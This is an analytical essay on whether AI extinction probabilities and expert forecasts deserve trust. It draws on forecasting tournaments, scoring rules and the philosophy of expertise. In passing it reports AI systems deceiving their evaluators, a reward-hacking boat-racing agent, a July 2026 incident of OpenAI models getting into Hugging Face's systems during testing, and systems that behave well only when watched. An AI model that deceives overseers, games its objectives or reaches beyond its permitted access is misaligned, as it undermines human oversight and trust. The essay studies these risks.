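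Even Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, calls the predictions "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Some of the assumptions are untestable, but researchers can test whether an AI system deceives the people evaluating it, and some systems have done so.

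### Why asteroids are different

Scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid impact reasonably well. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Scientists can then use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Using data from nuclear weapons tests, they can calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to make farming collapse worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this combination of induction and deduction works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on inventions nobody has made and on what governments do about them.

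Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of their essay, pointed out another difference. Astronomers can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, then estimate how much an attempt would help. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what people want is part of making a product that sells. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster, and if a warning makes them try harder, the figure should fall. Sharpe's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a forecaster can state what an estimate assumes, for instance that governments pass no new laws, and give another for the case where they do.

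Narayanan and Kapoor returned to asteroids the following year in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the outcome was already fixed. The 2 per cent reflected the limits of the measurements, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within ten years mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more research now would do little to reduce that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and research might establish whether it is. By this definition, catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) is a speculative risk, like YR4 and unlike nuclear war.

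Astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4's 2 per cent chance of impact by observing it more closely. They could calculate that figure from the known errors in their measurements. Nobody can do the same for misalignment, but a speculative risk is still a reason to investigate.

### Whether they have changed their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't withdrawn their argument. In the 2025 essay, they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". That September, they restated the wider thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) and announced a book on it for 2027. They also published a later version of the argument about probabilities with "(still)" added to the title.

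They do seem more hopeful about evidence than they were. In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction, and that better-founded forecasts were possible in theory but they didn't expect them soon. A year later they thought research could show whether the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold for the systems people are building. If it can, estimates of the risk might one day have a better basis.

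### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates?

Forecasters who can't explain a probability might still ask us to trust it because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor see several problems with this. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, we wouldn't start to expect aliens because someone with an excellent record on elections announced that they were about to land. Long-range forecasts also take too long to check. Researchers have tried to avoid this wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring in tests on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But if nobody has good evidence, forecasters may learn to repeat the published average.

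Their most striking objection concerns rare events, and it depends on how people score forecasts. There are two common methods:

- The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same forecast scores about −0.11 if the event doesn't happen and −2.30 if it does. Closer to zero is better.

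Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G knows it too but reports 1 per cent whenever it is lower than that, even for a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks.

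But these figures assume that F and G forecast different events. They would give identical forecasts for 99 per cent of events, but when their events differ, one may score better by luck. Most of the hundred million forecasts are needed to average out that luck. In a forecasting tournament, people usually answer the same questions, so F and G would score exactly the same whenever the true probability is above 1 per cent, and the luck would cancel out.

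Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case. Let e be G's floor (here 0.01) and p the true probability of an event. If p is below e, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about e − p when the event doesn't happen, and worse by ln(e/p) when it does. For example, if p is 0.3 per cent, F usually gains 0.007 and occasionally loses 1.2, for an average gain of about 0.003.

Averaged over all events, including those where the two agree, F's gain is about e²/4 per forecast, or 0.000025. The standard deviation of the gain (its typical variation between events) is about e/2, or 0.005. After N forecasts, F's expected lead is N × e²/4, and its standard deviation is √N × e/2. F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead when the expected lead is about 1.645 standard deviations, so N is about (3.29/e)², or 108,000. With the Brier score, the average gain is e³/3 and the standard deviation is e²/√3,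 so N is about 81,000.

| Forecasts needed to tell F from G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G forecast different events | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| F and G forecast the same events | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Of these, events with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

These figures are rough, but the number needed falls to around a hundred thousand under either score. Only the thousand or so rare events matter, and anyone can identify them because they are where F and G disagree. If G gives each of 1,100 events a 1 per cent chance, about eleven should happen, but only about five do.

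Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of thirty unrelated disasters within the next year. If those estimates are right, the chance that none happens is only about 4 per cent. So a track record can expose a habit of overestimating rare risks, at least in principle.

A track record can't justify a probability of extinction, because nobody has a large set of extinction forecasts to check. Survival to the deadline would tell us very little, because someone who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance also gave survival 90 per cent. A forecaster could build up a good record on smaller disasters, but we would still have to decide whether that skill carries over to extinction.

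Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of their range. They specify in a footnote that the best report is the average of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. The average is about 3.4 per cent, far above the middle value of 0.1 per cent. That average is the right figure for a bet, though it may look inflated, because the forecaster thinks there is a one in three chance that the risk is 10 per cent.

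### Reasons to state a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities are useful even for events with no precedent. People who refuse to give them still make forecasts, but they use words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which readers interpret differently. She cited a survey of 23 NATO officers who attached quite different probabilities to the same phrases.

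In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a more worried person puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1 per cent chance and the worried person 80 per cent, so the sceptic has more reason to revise their estimate. The sceptic's estimate of extinction risk rises to one in a thousand, while the worried person's rises only to 10.2 per cent.

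The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gave the attack a 1 per cent chance can raise their estimate of extinction by at most a factor of a hundred if the attack happens, and by that much only if they thought extinction would never happen without such an attack. Their estimate could therefore rise to one in ten thousand at most. The mistake supports Hickman's case, though, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

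Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, some news articles said it wouldn't happen, and President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. She is right that these numbers were easier to follow than the headlines. But this is a single success, chosen by someone who worked for the site, and the question had an answer within three months.

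Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousandth of that or less. Khan's figure does show how large a risk she considered compatible with optimism, which we couldn't have learned from the word alone.

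Aryeh Englander, another reader of the 2024 essay, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked whether the same objection applies to its authors' own claims. They had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe). If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it. Englander didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI. He agreed with the authors that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, and added that the same should hold if it is high.

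The argument that people who want to restrict others owe them a justification is about fairness, and it doesn't make the authors' prediction any more reliable. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay was more careful. It still opposed limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, but said that this "might" make catastrophic risks worse, and granted that it might help to contain a superintelligence.

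### How a layperson can choose between experts

A person who can't check an expert's reasoning may still be able to judge the expert. In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, who has no opinions on a subject or doesn't trust the ones they have, can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
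- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past records.

Novices can't judge most of an expert's arguments directly, because the arguments depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess. But when two experts debate, a novice can notice that one answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman takes this as a sign that the first has more expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater can seem well informed just by being fluent.

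Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they have copied one another. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of two). Learning the expert's opinion then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If another equally good expert has studied the evidence separately and agrees, the odds double again. But a devoted follower would agree with the expert whether the claim was true or false, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of one and adds nothing. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold. If a follower chose carefully whom to follow, for instance, we learn something about the person they chose.

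Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that the astronomer knows something they don't.

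Predictions of extinction will never become easy to check in this way, at least not in time to help anyone. Goldman's definition of an expert raises another difficulty. In the strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions in their field and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, they may only know the evidence thoroughly and what other specialists think of it. Many people are experts in the weaker sense on whether AI will cause extinction, but nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense.

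### What an expert can still tell us

A single interview with an AI expert may contain a measurement, an explanation of how something could go wrong, a forecast for next year, a p(doom) and a demand for new laws. A layperson has much better reasons to defer to the expert on some of these than on others.

Experts keep nearly all of their advantage on measured facts. Specialists can test an AI system and repeat one another's tests, which most people can't do, and deep uncertainty about the future doesn't change that. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios, and a layperson has no better source on that question.

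People who have worked inside AI companies can also report what their colleagues believe. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses that prospect but thinks Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies put him in a position to say what people there commonly believe. Coxon's account is good evidence of their beliefs, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

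Claims about mechanisms explain how something could happen. Experts have a large advantage on such claims within their own field, but it may disappear outside it. AI researchers know, for example, that a system trained to maximise a score may find a way to do so that nobody wanted. In a boat-racing game, one system learned to score points by circling and hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

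But an account of human extinction also has to explain what kills people. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus complains that most people in the industry who fear extinction know very little about the fields that study its possible causes. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined some possible causes, namely nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that they couldn't rule out extinction, but that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints. A layperson might therefore trust an AI researcher on whether a system could hide its goals, and a virologist on whether a virus could kill everyone.

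Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerously literal-minded AI would be stopped early. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail its early tests, they say, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This is mostly a claim about how organisations behave, which is outside their field. The incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, raises a difficulty for the argument because the models were being tested at the time, and early tests protect people only if the system can't do serious harm during them.

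Near-term forecasts are less secure than measurements, but an expert may still be usefully better at them, and a layperson can soon check. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts, and they think a good record of predicting when AI will reach various milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well again. But the wording of the question matters a great deal. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think are a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers. Their own predictions can be checked too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their 2025 essay, claims that events have already refuted, or soon will refute, some of their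 predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

Experts lose most of their advantage over laypeople when they give long-run probabilities. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts making judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance. That may be too pessimistic here, since someone who understands current AI systems can at least rule out some bad arguments about future ones. But it is hard to see how anyone could use this knowledge to tell whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 20. A layperson can reasonably take Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent to mean that a well-informed man considers the danger serious, and ignore the difference between 10 and 20. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99 per cent, but nothing he could know about today's systems would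 justify choosing that figure over 99 per cent.

When experts give policy advice, they combine technical knowledge with guesses about the future and opinions about what matters. An AI researcher may know better than almost anyone whether a proposed test would catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. But they have no special knowledge of whether a foreign government would keep to a treaty, or of how much risk is worth accepting for new medicines. An expert who says governments should halt AI development, or leave it alone, deserves extra trust on the technical part of the argument but has to persuade people of the rest.

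## What forecasting records show

Alvin Goldman's advice to look at an expert's record helps in judging extinction forecasts only if skill at questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to find out whether it does. In 2022 its researchers asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. They also asked the same people dozens of questions that would have answers within a few years, and some of those answers are now known.

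### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another post by the institute gives the reverse. Hadshar's table contains AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, and someone probably swapped the two figures.

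Before the tournament, people who wanted a number often quoted *The Precipice*, which gives the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates for several dangers. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

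Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to respond to each other. Finally, every team saw what the other teams had concluded. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the process.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100. The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their explanations most useful. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger and his colleagues tested this method on 1,500 members of the public and found that it produced better short-run forecasts than no incentive.

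The tournament's headline figures are mostly participants' stated beliefs, which were not rewarded for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the worry that forecasters would lean towards low numbers because nobody can collect a prize after the world ends. Most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuading teammates, so this incentive probably had little effect.

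### The estimates

The table gives the median forecasts for AI that Hadshar reports. The experts are the 29 or 30 participants who specialised in AI.

| By the end of | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |

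The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high, so in proportion the two groups disagreed most about the near future. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Medians don't show how much people differed within each group. The gap of a hundredfold or more that Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out shows the spread better. Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted others' forecasts. For extinction by 2100, these were 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for AI experts, far below the medians for the full groups. The top fifth of experts was only five people.

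Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 per cent, so the experts did not give higher numbers for everything. Karger thinks the groups agreed because there is a physical record to start from. But individuals who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have seen real connections between these dangers, or they may just have been more pessimistic, and Karger says we can't tell which from the data.

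The way the organisers recruited people also affects what the medians mean. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many members of that movement work on extinction risks. Karger told Rodriguez that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crosswords or read. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. The medians of 3 and 0.38 per cent therefore describe the views of the people who volunteered, and nobody knows how closely those views match the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

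The wording of the question may matter more than who answered it. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction by AI was 2 per cent, between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. They then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people again chose the lowest number listed, so their answers may have meant only "very unlikely". As of 2024, nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters. People who think about probability for a living should be harder to sway, but the result is a good reason to put little weight on the exact figures.

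The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the dangers. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. Over that time, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

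Some of the fall might be due to experts dropping out rather than being persuaded. Another reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Suppose seven experts give estimates of 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. Their median is 6. If the three most worried then leave, the median drops to 2.5, although no one has revised a forecast. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, and that the final figures are representative. He may be right about the first point, but it doesn't tell us whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed.

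The participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that people can learn much from each other in a comment thread about something so complicated. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

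Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the participants' failure to persuade one another. Rather than weighing the evidence impartially, participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will ever show them to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were, a pattern the researchers think fits this explanation.

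That explanation can't show that the worried were wrong. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters didn't change their views much either, so they may also have been looking for confirmation.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a longer discussion. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

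### What happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how forecasters did on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. They did badly on AI. For three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and one competition, the institute reported the probability each group of forecasters had given to the actual result.

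| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

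One surprise wouldn't prove much, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they shouldn't count as four separate mistakes, because language models improving faster than people expected explains most of each result.

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters. If the four questions were independent, the experts' probabilities would make these results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities would. If a single underlying fact decided all four, only the hardest question would matter, and the ratio would be about four (8.6 divided by 2.3). The true ratio is somewhere in between, which is decent evidence that the AI experts understood the pace of AI better in 2022, though they still thought an olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely.

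On the climate questions, superforecasters and experts both expected more progress than occurred, so forecasters, even superforecasters, are not always too cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

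The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and the AI experts happened to work in a field where it did. Four related results can't rule that out.

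Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the third percentile. Some people's judgements about the future are therefore better than others', at least for questions like these.

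But the individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule.

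These rules did well partly because most of what was being forecast changed little. As of 2022, no AI had won an olympiad gold, so the rule of no change would have missed the later win. A good average score from such a rule is a reason to be humble about expert forecasts, but it is not evidence about a danger that would be a break with the past.

### Whether the accurate forecasters were more worried

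The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose view of the distant future to trust. It would be some reason to worry if the people who forecast 2024 accurately were also the most worried about 2100, and some reassurance if they were the least worried.

The institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

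This result doesn't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the AI experts' 3 per cent on the grounds that superforecasters have the best records. It doesn't favour the experts' figure either. They expected the olympiad result a little sooner, but across all the questions the more worried participants were no more accurate.

Forecasting skill may still have something to do with judging long-run risk, because the test could hardly have found a connection even if there was one. Karger said in 2024, before the results were in, that he expected them to be muddled. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts for the next few years were very similar. When two groups make nearly the same predictions, no result can favour one of them by much. Suppose the worried group gives an event a 60 per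 cent chance and the calm group gives it 55. If the event happens, the odds that the worried group has the better picture of the world rise by only 9 per cent. Even if ten separate events like this all happened, those odds would little more than double.

The 22 people in the later discussion ran into the same difficulty. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about AI. One was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they gave it only about a 1 per cent chance. Karger put the initial gap between the sides at about 25 percentage points, and said that the best question would on average close only about one point of it.

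Forecasting records can be cited in support of either side. Hadshar notes that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. If that skill goes with accuracy about 2100, it favours the lower estimates. But the superforecasters did better at this mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may have done well because they knew each other's views. In support of higher estimates, a reader of the institute's announcement listed three forecasters or forecasting groups with excellent recent records, all of whom put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did, though he admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed it because he agreed with them.

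### The expert panel since 2025

Forecasters might have learned from the mistakes they made before ChatGPT. In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public to track what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The panel's programming forecasts were also too low. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

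The forecast was wrong, but the miss was less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The forecast of 14 per cent therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three.

Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Participants predicted the length of the longest task that an AI system could complete at a given success rate, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours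 by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines forecasts that volunteers made about a year ahead. Their medians were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, they were 20 percentage points too low, partly because some people had not extended the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth but overestimated how much the public would care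 about AI. Perhaps people forecast better over one year than over three, or perhaps people who volunteer for such a survey follow AI more closely than most experts do.

By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it did. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. To count as AGI, an affordable system had to outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

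The superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. The definitions and many of the participants have changed, so the dates from the two projects can't be compared directly, but superforecasters as a group no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than the experts do.

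The institute also asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

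According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics found an error in how the institute had handled a question about other people's future judgements, and the institute revised its report. The answer to the AGI question also depends on a future judgement, namely what the panel will agree to call AGI.

### Capability and danger

Forecasters, and especially superforecasters, have often underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. Concluding that they also underestimated the danger requires assuming that risk rises in proportion to capability. The tournament offers a rough way to check how much participants' risk estimates depended on capability.

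After the forecasting tournament ended, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who goes from doubting that AGI will arrive by 2070 to being sure of it should therefore be about four times as worried as before. On these figures, the experts would still be six times as worried as the superforecasters. The fourfold increase may be too large, because the new question, unlike the earlier one, was not limited to extinction caused by AI.

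Most of the disagreement, then, is about what powerful AI would do rather than when it will exist. Other forecasts in the tournament showed the same pattern. The median dates for advanced AI were fairly close, at 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. But the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2 or 3 per cent.

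How much a calm person should change their mind depends on why they were calm. Some participants argued that making models bigger might stop improving them, so progress would need new breakthroughs. The results since 2022 have weakened that argument, and anyone who relied on it should now be more worried. But an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics has very little bearing on the arguments other participants made, which were that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, or that people would defend themselves.

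People can raise their forecasts of AI's capabilities without becoming more afraid of it. In the 2026 survey, 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of the experts and 42 per cent of the public. The superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact more than anyone else. Their optimism isn't evidence that AI is safe, because someone can expect a positive effect and still think there is a small chance of disaster.

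The next large set of tournament questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent, so if he has, that will be strong evidence that the experts were better at judging the pace of AI. The participants also forecast the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030, but both groups thought our survival until then almost certain, so it will be almost no evidence of which group was right about the danger.

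## What fame, position and motive show

Nobody's forecasting record shows whom to believe about extinction, so people often judge the speaker by other facts, such as whether they have won a Nobel Prize, work at an AI company or have something to sell. These facts matter only if they affect how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

### How far one warning should move a listener

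Suppose an insider at an AI company would warn the public with probability 0.6 if the danger were real. If it were not, the insider would still warn with probability 0.3, perhaps from misreading the evidence or wanting attention. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2. If a listener gave the danger a 1 per cent chance of being real before the warning, the odds were 1 to 99. The warning doubles them to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent.

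Now suppose the insider raises the alarm about every new technology, and would have warned with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real. The ratio is 1, so the warning tells the listener nothing and their estimate returns to 1 per cent. It would fall below 1 per cent only if the insider were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and few people behave that way. Showing that a warner has a bad motive can therefore cancel the warning's effect on the estimate, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

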